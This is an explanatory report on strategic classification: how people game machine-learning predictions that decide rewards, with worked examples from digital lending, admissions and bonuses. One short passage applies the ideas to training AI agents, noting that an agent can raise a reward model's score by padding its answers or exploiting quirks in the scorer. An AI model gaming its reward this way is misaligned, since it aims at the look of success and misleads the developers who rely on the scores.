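# Strategic behaviour when rewards depend on an algorithmic classifier's predictions

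## What happens when a prediction decides a reward

Strategic classification is the study of machine-learning predictions that people have a reason to influence. Banks that lend according to predicted repayment give applicants such a reason. So do schools that admit pupils on predicted grades, researchers who pay volunteers according to an AI grader's marks, and companies that train one AI system to score well with another. Economists encountered the problem first, in taxation and monetary policy, and computer scientists have worked on it mostly since the 2010s. The field has several names. In the 2025 survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality*, Podimata prefers "incentive-aware" to "strategic" because people do not always respond to incentives by cheating.

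### Classifiers, features and rules

A classifier is a model trained on data to predict a category, such as "will repay" or "will default". This report also uses the word for models that predict a number and AI systems that grade writing, because the same reasoning applies to them. Features are the measured inputs, such as the number of calls a person made last week or the balance in a savings account. A label is the true answer for a past case, which the model learns to reproduce from the features. The decision rule turns features into a reward or a refusal. It may be a classifier with a cut-off, such as lending when the predicted chance of default is below 10%, or it may give a reward in proportion to a score. The designer chooses the rule and wants it to be accurate.

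A telephone company in a middle-income South American country moved 7,068 prepaid customers to plans with a monthly bill, which amounted to lending each of them about $30 a month. In *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment*, Björkegren and Grissen (2019) computed about 5,500 features from the customers' call and text records from before the switch, such as how erratic a person's usage was, whether it followed a monthly cycle, and how far the person travelled. They used these features to predict whether a customer would fall more than 15 days behind on the bill, as 11% did. Each feature was only weakly related to repayment, with the strongest having a correlation of about 0.16. But when the features were combined, the 20% of customers with the highest predicted risk defaulted 2.8 times as often as the 20% with the lowest.

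The designer fits a rule f by minimising its average error on past cases, for instance the average of (y − f(x))², where x stands for a person's features and y for the label. Those features record natural behaviour, meaning what a person would do if the reward did not depend on it. Once f decides who gets the reward, people may choose their behaviour with f in mind, and x becomes x(f). The designer now needs the average of (y − f(x(f)))² to be small, but the fitting procedure minimised a different quantity. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, trace the whole problem to this gap, which arises because standard training treats the relation between behaviour and outcome as stable when the reward changes it.

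The relation between features and outcomes can also change without gaming. When Björkegren and Grissen trained a standard model on earlier customers and tested it on later ones, its accuracy fell from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The test was rough, since it used shorter phone histories and only one later period. Nobody had rewarded those customers for their calling habits, so gaming probably didn't cause the drop. Ordinary drift has no particular direction, whereas gaming shifts the rewarded features in the direction that increases the reward.

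### Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, a British economist, gave the best-known statement of the problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. Central bankers had found steady relationships between the quantity of money and the rest of the economy, and hoped to use them to guide policy. Goodhart warned that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the sentence and notes that later writers have stretched its meaning a good deal.

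The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 article about audits of British universities, though people often credit it to Goodhart. Goodhart's own sentence fits machine learning better because a classifier is more or less a collection of observed statistical regularities, and a reward puts pressure on all of them at once.

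The American psychologist Donald Campbell had similarly argued, in versions going back to 1969, that the more weight officials give to a social statistic, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. In his 1976 critique, Robert Lucas argued that economists cannot forecast the effect of a new policy from old data alone, because people formed the habits in those data under the old policy and will revise them under the new one. Goodhart returned to the subject much later in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which studies a model that a designer fits to clean data and then applies to people who can alter their features at a cost. Nearly all the theory on strategic classification uses this set-up.

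### Borrowers and their phones

In 2012 the Commercial Bank of Africa launched M-Shwari, a savings and loan account that runs on Kenya's mobile money service, M-PESA. Applicants need no credit history. *Interest Rate Caps, Competition, and Strategic Borrowing* (Narayanan, Suri and Bharadwaj, 2026) describes how the bank scores each new customer from past M-PESA transactions and phone spending, then converts the score into a borrowing limit, which may be zero or as little as 100 shillings (about $1). A loan lasts 30 days and has a 7.5% fee. The bank tells customers their limit but never their score, and it raises the limit when they repay on time and when they save.

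Other lenders collect far more data. According to How we made it in Africa's *How calling your mother can help you get a micro-loan in Kenya*, the lender Tala has an app that draws on about 10,000 data points from a customer's phone. Tala had found that people repay better if they often call their mothers, save their contacts under both first name and surname, or play car-racing games instead of zombie games. Loan applicants who read the article could copy these habits. Typing in a surname, for example, takes a few seconds and doesn't make anyone more able to repay a loan.

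A hypothetical example shows how a real correlation can disappear once a lender rewards it. Of 1,000 loan applicants, half call their mothers every week. Among these 500 callers, 25 default (5%), compared with 75 of the 500 who don't call (15%). At first, the lender is right to offer weekly callers bigger loans. Then 300 of the others hear about this and start calling too, but their default rate stays at 15%. There are now 800 callers, of whom 70 default, a rate of 8.75% where the lender expected 5%. When the last 200 applicants start calling, the default rate among callers reaches 10% and the feature carries no information, even though nobody made a statistical mistake or faked a call.

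The result depends on who responds to the reward. If the 300 newcomers had all been people who were going to repay anyway, callers would default at a rate of 3.1% and the remaining non-callers at 37.5%, and the reward would have made the feature a better predictor of default. Goodhart's wording, "tend to", allows for such exceptions. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), in *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, an earlier version of their paper, found such cases in simulations where the ability to manipulate a feature was a sign of the quality they wanted to detect.

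In 2014, CGAP, a research group that works on financial services for poor people, interviewed M-Shwari users in Kenya. CGAP's *Digital Credit* describes customers who borrowed, repaid and immediately borrowed again because they believed this would raise their limits. At a fee of 7.5%, each 1,000-shilling loan cost them 75 shillings. That fee is a manipulation cost, which is what a person gives up to move a feature away from its natural level. A later survey in Kenya and Tanzania, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that qualifying for a larger loan was among the five most common reasons people gave for saving in digital accounts. Björkegren and colleagues add that several lenders restricted their lending after experiencing manipulation.

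This is good evidence that people respond, but weaker evidence of the damage, because interviews and surveys can't measure how much worse a lender's predictions became. M-Shwari also has some protection against strategic behaviour, because the bank computes the initial score only once, when the account opens, from records mostly created before the customer was thinking about a loan. The savings and repayments that later raise the limit don't have this protection.

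### Gaming and improvement

Gaming means changing features to get a better prediction without changing the quality the designer cares about, while improvement means changing features by changing that quality. In Podimata's examples, a person who opens extra credit cards to raise a credit score is gaming, because they become no more creditworthy, and a student who studies harder to meet an admissions threshold is improving, because they become a better candidate. She calls a feature causal if changing it also changes the label, and a proxy if it is only correlated with the label in the data.

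The same act can be gaming or improvement, depending on what the bank wants to predict. Kenya capped bank interest rates in September 2016, but the cap did not cover M-Shwari's loan fee. Narayanan and colleagues found that saving on M-Shwari then rose, mostly among riskier customers, and they interpret this as strategic saving to rebuild borrowing limits. The same law also raised the interest on deposits, so some customers may have saved more because of the better rate. If the strategic interpretation is correct and the bank uses balances to identify people who are thrifty by habit, these customers are gaming, because a deposit made to get a loan is evidence of wanting a loan. If the bank instead wants to predict who will have money when the loan falls due, the same deposit is an improvement, whatever the motive. To judge how much of each occurred, it would help to know whether the new savers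 later repaid better than their original scores predicted.

An exam-preparation course is improvement if a university wants students who already know the syllabus, but much of it is gaming if the university uses the exam to guess how quickly applicants will learn something new. Designers cannot say which responses to discourage until they have decided what the label stands for.

### Applicants, experiment participants and AI agents

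Loan applicants are the standard example in the literature, but the same structure appears in laboratory experiments and in the training of AI systems. In each case, a reward depends on a proxy for something harder to observe, and there is some disincentive to changing the proxy. The cases differ mainly in what the designer wants to learn and where the disincentive comes from.

A lender or employer wants to learn something about an applicant that was true before the classifier's rule existed. Applicants can game the rule by changing their features, but the money, time and know-how this takes vary from person to person, for reasons that may have nothing to do with repaying loans or doing a job well. An honest applicant who leaves every feature at its natural level can therefore lose out to a less deserving one who knows which features lead to a favourable prediction.

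A researcher who pays participants by a model's score, for example with a bonus for essays that an AI grader rates as persuasive, usually wants effort or honest answers, and participants who game the score spoil the data. But researchers have tools that a bank usually lacks. They can pay a randomly chosen group a flat fee and observe natural behaviour directly, and they can ask human readers to re-mark a sample of the essays.

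To train an AI agent, the developer scores its outputs with a reward model, a classifier trained on people's judgements of AI outputs. Training then adjusts the agent so that high-scoring outputs become more common. The agent has no natural behaviour in the sense that a human applicant does, and the closest equivalent is what it did before this training began. The closest equivalent to a manipulation cost is any penalty the developer sets for departing from that earlier behaviour, plus the computing power used in the search for higher scores. The agent doesn't have to understand the reward model or intend anything, and enough trial and error can turn up a quirk in the model that no human applicant would have found.

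Gaming and improvement are still distinct here, at least in principle. If a scorer favours long answers, an agent can raise its score by explaining things better or by padding. Manheim and Garrabrant describe the general danger as optimisation that continues past the point where the metric helps. Majka, Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, in *On the strength of goodhart's law*, point to recent attempts to formally distinguish cases where optimising a proxy serves the intended goal from those where it does harm.

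### The designer's tasks

Many organisations fit a rule first and deal with gaming when it appears. Björkegren and colleagues describe two common approaches. Some designers keep only the features that look hard to manipulate, although people can change most features with some effort. Others keep the rule secret and retrain it when its predictions get worse, so lenders learn about gaming from loans that have already gone bad.

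A more careful designer first predicts how people will respond to the rule, including which features they can change, how far, and with how much effort or expense. Designers usually assume that each person chooses a best response, the behaviour that yields the largest reward after subtracting the manipulation cost. The designer can then fit a strategy-robust rule, one that is accurate on the behaviour the rule itself will cause, and can give more weight to features that people change by improving. The designer then needs to test the rule on people who stand to gain the reward. The usual test, on old data held back from training, cannot detect gaming because those data contain none.

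The designer must then decide what to reveal about the rule. People who know how it works can game it more precisely, but they can also contest a wrong decision or see what would be worth improving. Once the rule is in use, the designer has to keep monitoring it, because people learn and tell their friends, and a feature that was hard to change last year may be easy to change now. Audits and penalties can make gaming less worthwhile where it occurs.

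## Predicting how people will respond to a rule

Most researchers predict how people will respond to a rule by starting from the model in *Strategic Classification* (2015), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues. Its opening example is a school that selects its pupils. Children tend to do better at school when their parents own more books, so the number of books at home should help the school predict who will succeed. But books are cheap, and parents who know that the school counts books can buy many that nobody reads.

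### The strategic classification game

Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a designer and the people who want the reward. It has three steps:

1. The designer, who knows what it costs people to change their features, publishes a rule f and commits to using it.
2. Each person sees the rule and decides whether to change their natural features x to some other features x′, at a cost that depends on both.
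3. The designer applies the rule to whatever features the person now has, and gives or refuses the reward.

The designer wants each decision to match the person's true label. In this model the label stays the same however much the features change, so every change is gaming. A person's best response is

x(f) = the x′ that maximises R·f(x′) − cost(x, x′),

where R is the value of the reward and f(x′) is 1 if the rule accepts x′ and 0 if it doesn't. Staying put costs nothing, so people who already pass do nothing. Those who would fail look for the cheapest features that the rule accepts, and switch to them if the cost is less than R. Otherwise they also stay where they are, because going halfway costs money and earns nothing.

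Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other sees it before responding. This order fits a bank that sets its lending criteria before people apply. Moving first also helps the designer, who can work out how people would respond to every possible rule and choose the one with the best result. A designer who keeps refitting the rule to the latest behaviour may eventually reach one that no longer needs changing. Committing does at least as well, because the designer could have announced that same rule, or a better one, at the start.

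The order can reverse in practice. If a website refits its rule every day while its users change their habits once a year, the users effectively move first. Goldner's lecture notes *Machine Learning and Incentives* (2023) cite a 2021 finding by Zrnic and colleagues that this order can suit both sides.

### A worked example with a cutoff

Suppose that a reward is worth 100 to everyone and that raising a score by one point costs 5. People with a natural score of 60 or more are qualified, and raising a score doesn't make anyone more qualified. Each person will raise their score by up to 20 points to get the reward, since 20 × 5 = 100. At exactly 20 points they only break even. Hardt and colleagues assume that people who would break even don't raise their scores, but this example assumes they do, to keep the numbers simple.

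A naive designer sets the cutoff at 60, and everyone with a natural score of 40 or more passes. With one applicant at each whole-number score from 1 to 100, 61 people pass, 20 of them unqualified. If the designer raises the cutoff to 80, only people with natural scores of 60 or more can reach it, so only the 41 qualified people pass. The extra 20 points on the cutoff cancel out the 20 points that everyone can add. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2023) make the more general point that if costs depend only on how far people move, a designer who can predict the response exactly loses no accuracy to gaming.

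Qualified applicants bear the cost of this accuracy. Someone at 70 now has to spend 50 to pass, and someone at 60 has to spend the full 100, which leaves them no better off than if they had failed. The 20 qualified people with scores from 60 to 79 spend a total of 1,050. Researchers call this total the social burden of the rule.

Now suppose that half the people face a cost of 10 per point, perhaps because they have less free time, and so will pay for only 10 points. To sort the low-cost half correctly, the designer needs a cutoff of 80. The high-cost half needs a cutoff of 70. With one person of each kind at every score from 1 to 100, the mistakes are as follows:

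| Cutoff | Unqualified people who pass | Qualified people who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 0 |
| 70 | 10 | 0 |
| 75 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 0 | 10 |

Every cutoff produces at least ten mistakes, and moving it between 70 and 80 only changes who benefits from them and who suffers. The difference between the two halves is manipulation noise, because it affects how easily people can game the rule but is unrelated to whether they are qualified. A designer who could see how easily each person can game the rule would use two cutoffs, but this information is usually private.

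No other pass-or-fail rule based on the score alone would help either. To let in a high-cost person at 60, the rule has to accept some score of 70 or below, and some unqualified low-cost person can always reach that score.

### When a designer can compute a good rule

Real rules usually use many features, and the designer has to learn a good one from a sample of labelled cases. Hardt and colleagues compare every rule with the "strategic maximum", the highest accuracy any rule can achieve once people best respond to it. They prove that, if the costs are separable, an algorithm can get as close to this maximum as the designer likes in reasonable computing time.

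Costs are separable when each set of features can be assigned a number and the cost of changing from one set to another is the new number minus the old one, or zero if the new number is lower. For example, if the number is the purchase price of a person's books, going from 50 books to 100 costs the price of the 50 extra books.

This leaves the designer far fewer rules to consider. People can switch freely between features with the same price, so accepting only some of those features achieves nothing. The designer may as well accept everyone whose features have a price above some threshold. The algorithm tries each threshold that could make a difference in the sample, works out who would end up passing, counts the mistakes, and keeps the threshold with the fewest. This is the same method as raising the cutoff from 60 to 80, with price in place of score. It works even when the true relation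 between features and labels is too complicated for any fast algorithm to learn, because the designer doesn't need to learn it.

The proof shows that the computing time is manageable, but it calls for a lot of data. To guarantee a result within five percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% confidence, the formula requires about 1.75 million labelled cases, although bounds like this are usually very pessimistic. A bigger limitation is that the strategic maximum may itself be low. If people's ability to repay has little to do with how hard their features would be to imitate, even the best rule will perform poorly.

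For costs in general, however, Hardt and colleagues show that getting very close to the strategic maximum is NP-hard. This means that no fast algorithm can do it in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. The result holds even if the costs behave like ordinary distances and the designer already knows everyone's true label. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves a similar result for locally optimal rules, roughly those that no small change would improve. No fast algorithm can always find one unless P = PLS, which few researchers expect to be true.

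The amount of data needed is a separate problem. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* (2026) gives a case in which a designer could learn a good rule from a limited number of examples if people didn't respond to it, but can't when they do, even though the costs of responding are very simple.

These are all worst-case results, and they shouldn't discourage a designer who uses an ordinary scoring formula. The same paper lists linear rules with common kinds of cost among the cases where learning is still possible.

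### Rewards that rise with the score

Many rewards have no cutoff. An employer might pay a base amount a plus b for every point of a score x. Suppose a person's natural score is x₀ and the cost of moving away from it is (c/2)(x − x₀)², so that the first point is cheap and each further point costs more than the last. The person chooses x to maximise

a + bx − (c/2)(x − x₀)².

An extra point always earns b, and it costs c(x − x₀). The person stops when the two are equal, which happens at

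x = x₀ + b/c.

If b is 2 and c is 0.5, the person moves up by 4 points, spending 4 to earn an extra 8. The size of the move doesn't depend on the base payment or the natural score. If c is the same for everyone, all the scores rise by 4, the ranking doesn't change, and the designer can recover the natural scores by subtracting 4.

Podimata notes that most of the literature uses one of these two kinds of reward, a pass mark or a payment that rises with the score. People respond to them quite differently. In the first version of the cutoff example, with a pass mark of 80, people at 30 and 90 do nothing, while someone at 60 raises their score by 20 points. Everyone who moves stops at exactly 80, so no one is left with a score between 60 and 79. Under a linear reward, everyone raises their score a little and no such gap appears.

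A bigger reward also has different effects under the two rules. Doubling b in the linear rule doubles everyone's shift. With a cutoff and the same quadratic cost, people will move up to √(2R/c) points, so doubling the reward R raises that maximum by only about 41%. Only people who were previously just too far from the cutoff respond to the increase.

How people respond to a rule depends on how both the cost and the reward change as the score rises. If each extra point always costs 5, a reward of 4 per point has no effect, while a reward of 6 per point leads everyone to raise their score as far as they can.

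When the rule has several features, the shape of the cost also determines which of them people will change. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) studies linear rules where each feature has its own constant cost per unit. The best response is to change only the feature that raises the score most per unit of cost. If a phone call adds 3 points and costs 1, and a deposit adds 5 points and costs 5, applicants will make calls and no deposits. With quadratic costs for each feature, they would do some of both, because each additional call would cost more than the last.

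### Muddled information

Subtracting b/c works only if everyone has the same c. With b = 2, a person with a natural score of 50 and a c of 0.2 moves up by 10 points and scores 60. A person with a natural score of 58 and a c of 1 moves up by 2 and also scores 60. The designer can't tell them apart, because the final score combines two unknowns, the natural score and the amount of gaming.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Muddled Information*, distinguish a person's natural action, which is what they would do if no reward depended on it, from their gaming ability. Gaming ability can include skill, money and willingness to bend the rules. They find that as the stakes rise or manipulation becomes easier, people's behaviour reveals more about their gaming ability and less about their natural action.

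Their companion paper, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), has a linear version in which this effect is easy to calculate. Each person's score is their natural action plus their gaming ability multiplied by b, the weight the designer puts on the score. If natural actions and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated, the score can explain 1/(1 + b²) of the variation in natural actions. It explains all of the variation when the weight is 0, but the designer is then ignoring the score. The share falls to 80% at a weight of 0.5, 50% at 1, and 20% at 2. A designer may therefore want to give a feature less weight than the data seem to justify.

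However, the two qualities are often related. Frankel and Kartik expect them to be positively correlated in school testing, because richer families tend to provide both better schooling and more coaching for the test. With a correlation of 0.5 and a weight of 1, the score explains 75% of the variation, compared with 50% when there is no correlation. The simulations by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight showed the same effect.

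For online shops, the correlation between quality and gaming may well be negative, since a seller who buys fake reviews may also cut corners on the product. If the correlation is −0.5, the score explains only 25% of the variation in quality when gaming has a weight of 1, and none when it has a weight of 2. At higher weights, sellers with better ratings tend to be worse.

A score can still reveal people's quality when some find it easier to game than others. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of signalling, better candidates always find it easier to raise their score, so they raise it further than the others and an observer can still tell them apart. The score becomes less informative only if people also differ in a second way that doesn't follow from their quality.

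Frankel and Kartik show that muddling can leave existing observers with worse information when more observers can see a person's behaviour. If landlords start to check credit scores, for example, people have more reason to game them, and the scores may become less useful to banks.

### When the assumptions fail

These predictions depend on the designer knowing people's costs, and on people knowing the rule and responding to it perfectly. According to Podimata, most of the literature makes all of these assumptions, and much of it also assumes that everyone has the same costs.

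A small error in estimating costs can cause many qualified people to fail. Suppose the designer in the cutoff example believes that a point costs 5 when it costs 6.25. People will then raise their scores by at most 16 points, so with a cutoff of 80, the qualified people from 60 to 63 fail. That is four applicants out of 100 if scores are evenly spread, but it could be nearly all of them if scores are concentrated in that range.

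Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that a linear rule with many features can fail if the assumed costs are even slightly wrong. However small the error, there is some population for which a rule that would be perfect under those costs does no better than a coin toss. They constructed this population as a worst case, so a designer with a rough estimate of the costs shouldn't expect anything so bad. But Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, even when their assumptions about costs were well off and there was only a little gaming.

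Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld recommend choosing a range of costs that probably includes the true one, then picking the rule whose worst result over that range is least bad. If a point could cost from 5 to 6.25, a cutoff of 78 misclassifies at most two applicants at either extreme. The drawback is that a very wide range leads to a very cautious rule.

A designer who can use a rule many times can learn from how people respond. In *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026) replace the costs with a list of the changes each person can make. Under their algorithm, the designer accepts everyone in some randomly chosen rounds and tells people beforehand, so nobody has a reason to game the rule in those rounds and the designer sees their natural features. A lender could do the same with a small group of applicants, if it was willing to bear the extra defaults.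 But Hutton and colleagues assume that the designer has the full list of possible changes. Without it, they note, the number of mistakes may grow in proportion to the number of rules under consideration.

The rule may also change the costs of gaming it. When American colleges made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic, demand and prices for test preparation fell, and families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty* (Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh, 2026) models a college that knows this year's costs but has only a rough idea of how this year's rule will affect next year's costs. In the paper's simulations, based partly on real admissions data, the best plan was to accept somewhat worse decisions in the first year in return for better ones in the second. Part of the benefit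 came from making gaming more expensive for later applicants. To plan this way, the college would need a fair idea of how the coaching market responds to its rules, which is hard to get.

People are also less well informed and less precise than the model requires, and experiments suggest that they misread rules. With a cutoff, even a small misreading can waste all of a person's effort, because someone who thinks the pass mark is 78 when it is 80 will work to reach 78 and get nothing. According to Podimata, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2021) found that standard methods break down when people depart from the exact best response, and suggested that designers assume people respond to a slightly blurred version of the rule. Chen and colleagues (2020) assume even less, only that there is a limit to how far anyone can move.

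Many employers and universities use a series of tests, which also complicates prediction. Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Strategic Screening*, show that this can make gaming easier, because people no longer have to meet a test's requirement once they have passed it. In their example, a person has two features, both at 0, and the effort needed for a change is the straight-line distance. The first test requires 4 times the second feature minus 3 times the first to be at least 1, and the second test requires the first feature to be at least 1.

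To pass both tests at once, the person has to move to (1, 1), a distance of about 1.41. If the tests are taken in sequence, the person can move to (0, 0.25) for the first and then to (1, 0.25) for the second, a total distance of 1.25, though they would then fail the first test if they retook it. The difference can be much larger when the boundaries of the two tests are nearly parallel. But Cohen and colleagues find that separate tests can still serve the designer better than a combined one, if each is strict enough that no unqualified person gets through.

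A sequence of tests can also make honest effort more attractive. In *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026), people move up and down a series of levels, and the classifier leaves them where they are when it is unsure. At each level they can improve their skills or game the test, and gaming is easier. But skills carry over to later tests, although they fade with time, while the effects of gaming disappear after each test. If each level is only a little harder than the one before, a person who always improves can do better in the long run than a person who always games. If the levels are badly chosen, the reverse happens, and people with no qualifications can reach very high levels.

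## Fitting a rule that allows for the response

A designer who knows that people will respond to a rule can fit it in one of three ways. The easiest is to fit it once to natural behaviour and ignore gaming, which gives a naive rule. The designer can also start with the naive rule and keep refitting it as people respond, or work out the responses beforehand and fit a strategy-robust rule.

### One feature, three procedures

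Suppose a company wants to pay each employee a bonus equal to y, a measure of skill that it can't observe. Instead it sees a score x, which equals y as long as no money depends on the score. Skill has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The company pays a + bx, where a is a constant that everyone gets and b is the weight on the score.

Half of the employees can't game the score. The other half raise it by 2b, which is the response b/c to a linear reward when c = 0.5. The two halves are equally skilled on average. This example is adapted from one by Frankel and Kartik.

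A gamer with skill y ends up with a score of y + 2b, which adds 2b² to the bonus. The company can lower the constant by b² so that bonuses are right on average, but gamers still get b² too much and everyone else b² too little. Bonuses also vary less than skill does if b is below 1. The average squared error, or loss, is therefore

(1 − b)² + b⁴.

The first term is the loss from paying too little attention to real differences in skill, and the second is the loss from gaming.

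If the company fits the rule once, on the old data, the naive weight is 1 because x equals y, and the company expects no errors. Its actual loss is 1, which it could also get by ignoring the score and paying everyone the same. If it also keeps the old constant, it overpays by 1 on average and the loss rises to 2.

Suppose the company retrains its rule on data collected under the current weight, b. Gaming adds b² to the variance of the scores but no information about skill, so the weight that best fits the new data is 1/(1 + b²). Starting from 1, the company's weights are 0.5, 0.8, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and they eventually settle at 0.682, with a loss of 0.318.

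The company can fit the rule in advance by finding the b that minimises (1 − b)² + b⁴. The minimum occurs where 2b³ + b = 1, which gives a weight of 0.590 and a loss of 0.289.

Retraining achieves most of the possible improvement here, and fitting in advance reduces the remaining loss by another 9%. But the company also bears losses during retraining. Even if it corrects the constant every time, these are 1, 0.31, 0.45, 0.29 and 0.36 in the first five rounds.

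### Why a good rule gives the feature too little weight

The strategy-robust rule looks wrong when checked against the data collected under it. When the weight is 0.590, employees who score one point above average are about 0.74 points more skilled than average, so the company underpays its high scorers and overpays its low scorers. An analyst who regressed skill on score in these data would recommend a weight of 0.74.

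Frankel and Kartik split the loss into two parts to explain why the company should ignore this advice. Information loss is the error that would remain if the company made the best linear use of the scores it receives. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using those scores in some other way.

| Rule | Weight | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the score | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
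| Strategy-robust | 0.590 | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| Retrained | 0.682 | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| Naive | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Retraining stops when the misallocation loss is zero. Lowering the weight slightly from that point adds almost nothing to this loss, because the loss curve is flat at its minimum. But even a small reduction in the weight discourages gaming and so makes the scores more informative. Going from 0.682 to 0.672, for example, adds about 0.0004 to the misallocation loss and cuts the information loss by about 0.006. Frankel and Kartik prove that the best linear rule always puts less weight on the feature than a retrained rule with a positive weight, and less than a regression on the data it generates would suggest.

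If the company follows the analyst's advice, its loss at first falls from 0.289 to 0.258, because employees are still responding to the old weight. Once they respond to the new weight of 0.74, the loss rises to 0.370. Further refits bring the weight back to 0.682, with a loss of 0.318. To keep the benefit of the lower weight, the company has to reject a change that its own data suggest would reduce the loss. It can still update the constant at any time, because a payment that everyone receives gives nobody a reason to game the rule.

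Competition can make it impossible to commit to a rule that underuses the data. Frankel and Kartik point out that a bank that underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage to banks that use them fully, although all of them would get better information if they all held back. They suggest that the government could intervene or the banks could collude. A search engine or a large online shop has more freedom to commit, because websites and sellers respond mainly to its rule.

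A company that only produces scores may also be able to commit on behalf of those who use them. Ian Ball's *Scoring Strategic Agents* (2019) extends Frankel and Kartik's model to several features and studies how such a company should combine them into one number. A lender can use the number however it likes, but it can't restore the weight on a feature it never sees. With only one feature this wouldn't work, because the lender could scale the score back up. Ball also finds that, under certain conditions, a designer who can commit should respond less to every feature than one who retrains.

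How far the best weight falls below the retrained weight depends on who can game. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, Frankel and Kartik show that the best weight is never below about 79% of the retrained weight. The gains from commitment can be much larger if low-quality people are the better gamers. In an extreme case, the retrained rule is almost worthless while the committed rule is almost perfect. If low-quality people game only a little, the best weight can be higher than the naive one, because their gaming squeezes the scores together and each remaining point of difference indicates a larger difference in quality.

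The advice to underweight also assumes that the designer cares about natural behaviour. An employer who mainly wants people who are good at raising their scores, perhaps because that ability also helps in the job, may do better with a higher weight than retraining would give.

Retraining has the practical advantage that the designer doesn't need to know anyone's manipulation costs. But in this example, the company needs only a rough estimate of those costs to do better than retraining. Gamers raise their scores by 2b, and any estimate of that increase from about 1.4b to 2.9b is close enough.

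### Performative prediction and when retraining settles

Computer scientists study retraining as part of a wider subject called performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the thing it predicts. Examples include gaming and a traffic app whose forecasts lead drivers to change their routes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues introduced the framework in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a rule stable if it best fits the data it causes, and optimal if no other rule would have a lower loss once the data have changed in response. In the company's case, 0.682 is stable and 0.590 is optimal.

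They prove that retraining converges to a single stable rule if

ε < γ/L.

Here ε is the most that the data can move when the rule changes by one unit, γ is the smallest curvature of the loss as the rule varies, and L is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change when the rule or the data change. Roughly speaking, people must not respond too strongly, and the loss must have a clear minimum for each set of data. Stable and optimal rules are also provably close together when ε is small, so a designer can retrain without losing much if people barely respond to the rule.

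In the company's case, an error of 0.1 in the weight becomes an error of about 0.06 in the opposite direction after the next refit, so the errors shrink towards zero with repeated refits. They would not shrink if gamers raised their scores by more than 4b instead of 2b.

Suppose people raise their scores by 6b, where b is the weight the company puts on the score. The loss becomes (1 − b)² + 9b⁴, and retraining eventually alternates between a weight of 0.87, with a loss of 5.2, and a weight of 0.13, with a loss of 0.76. At the high weight, people game so much that the score looks nearly useless, so the company cuts the weight. Gaming then almost disappears and the score looks reliable again, so the company raises the weight. Fitting a rule that allows for gaming in advance gives a weight of exactly 1/3 and a loss of 0.56.

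The company could stop the swings by moving only halfway to the new weight at each refit. The weight would then settle at 0.40, with a loss of 0.60. This is much better than alternating, but the rule is stable, not optimal.

### The strategy-robust estimator

With many features, a designer can't find the best weights with a line of algebra. Björkegren and colleagues developed an estimator for this case. In its general form, the designer chooses the rule f that minimises

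the average of (y − f(x(f)))² + R(f),

where x(f) is the behaviour that f will cause and R(f) is an optional penalty for complicated rules. The only change from ordinary fitting is that x(f) replaces x, but the designer now needs a model of how people respond.

Björkegren and colleagues mostly use linear rules and quadratic costs, which make the response easy to compute. If b is now a list of weights, one for each feature, a person with natural behaviour x₀ moves to x₀ + C⁻¹b. C is a table of that person's manipulation costs. Its diagonal holds the cost of changing each feature, and the other entries record whether changing one feature makes it easier or harder to change another. The designer minimises the average of

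(y − a − b·(x₀ + C⁻¹b))²,

plus the penalty. With one feature, a C of 0.5 for half of the people and an infinite C for the rest, this gives the company's formula again.

The designer first uses a sample of people with known labels to estimate their natural behaviour and how manipulation costs vary among them. Björkegren and colleagues did this in Kenya by offering people randomly chosen rewards. A computer then searches for the constant and weights with the smallest loss, calculating how everyone would respond to each set it tries and how large the errors would be. Since the designer won't know each future applicant's costs, the computer draws several possible costs for each person from the estimated distribution and averages the results.

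Ordinary regression chooses weights that leave the errors uncorrelated with the features. The strategy-robust estimator differs by using the features as they will be after people respond, and by allowing for how behaviour would change again if the weights changed. A rule that has been retrained until it stopped changing also fits the changed behaviour, but the designer treats that behaviour as fixed at each refit, so retraining leads to 0.682 in the company's case rather than 0.590.

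If nobody can game the rule, the estimator gives the same rule as ordinary regression. If everyone has the same costs of gaming, only the constant has to change. The weights need to change when those costs differ, because manipulation then adds noise.

The estimator can also use gaming as a sign of quality when it is one. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case in which the people the designer was looking for found gaming easier. The naive rule's loss fell from 24.6 to 20.5 once people responded, and the strategy-robust rule's loss was 10.4. Nearly all of the difference between the two rules came from the constant, so correcting only the average payment would have worked almost as well. When the same people found gaming harder, the naive rule's loss rose to 80.1, compared with 29.5 for the strategy-robust rule. Correcting the constant would have reduced the naive rule's loss only to about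 70, so the weights mattered much more.

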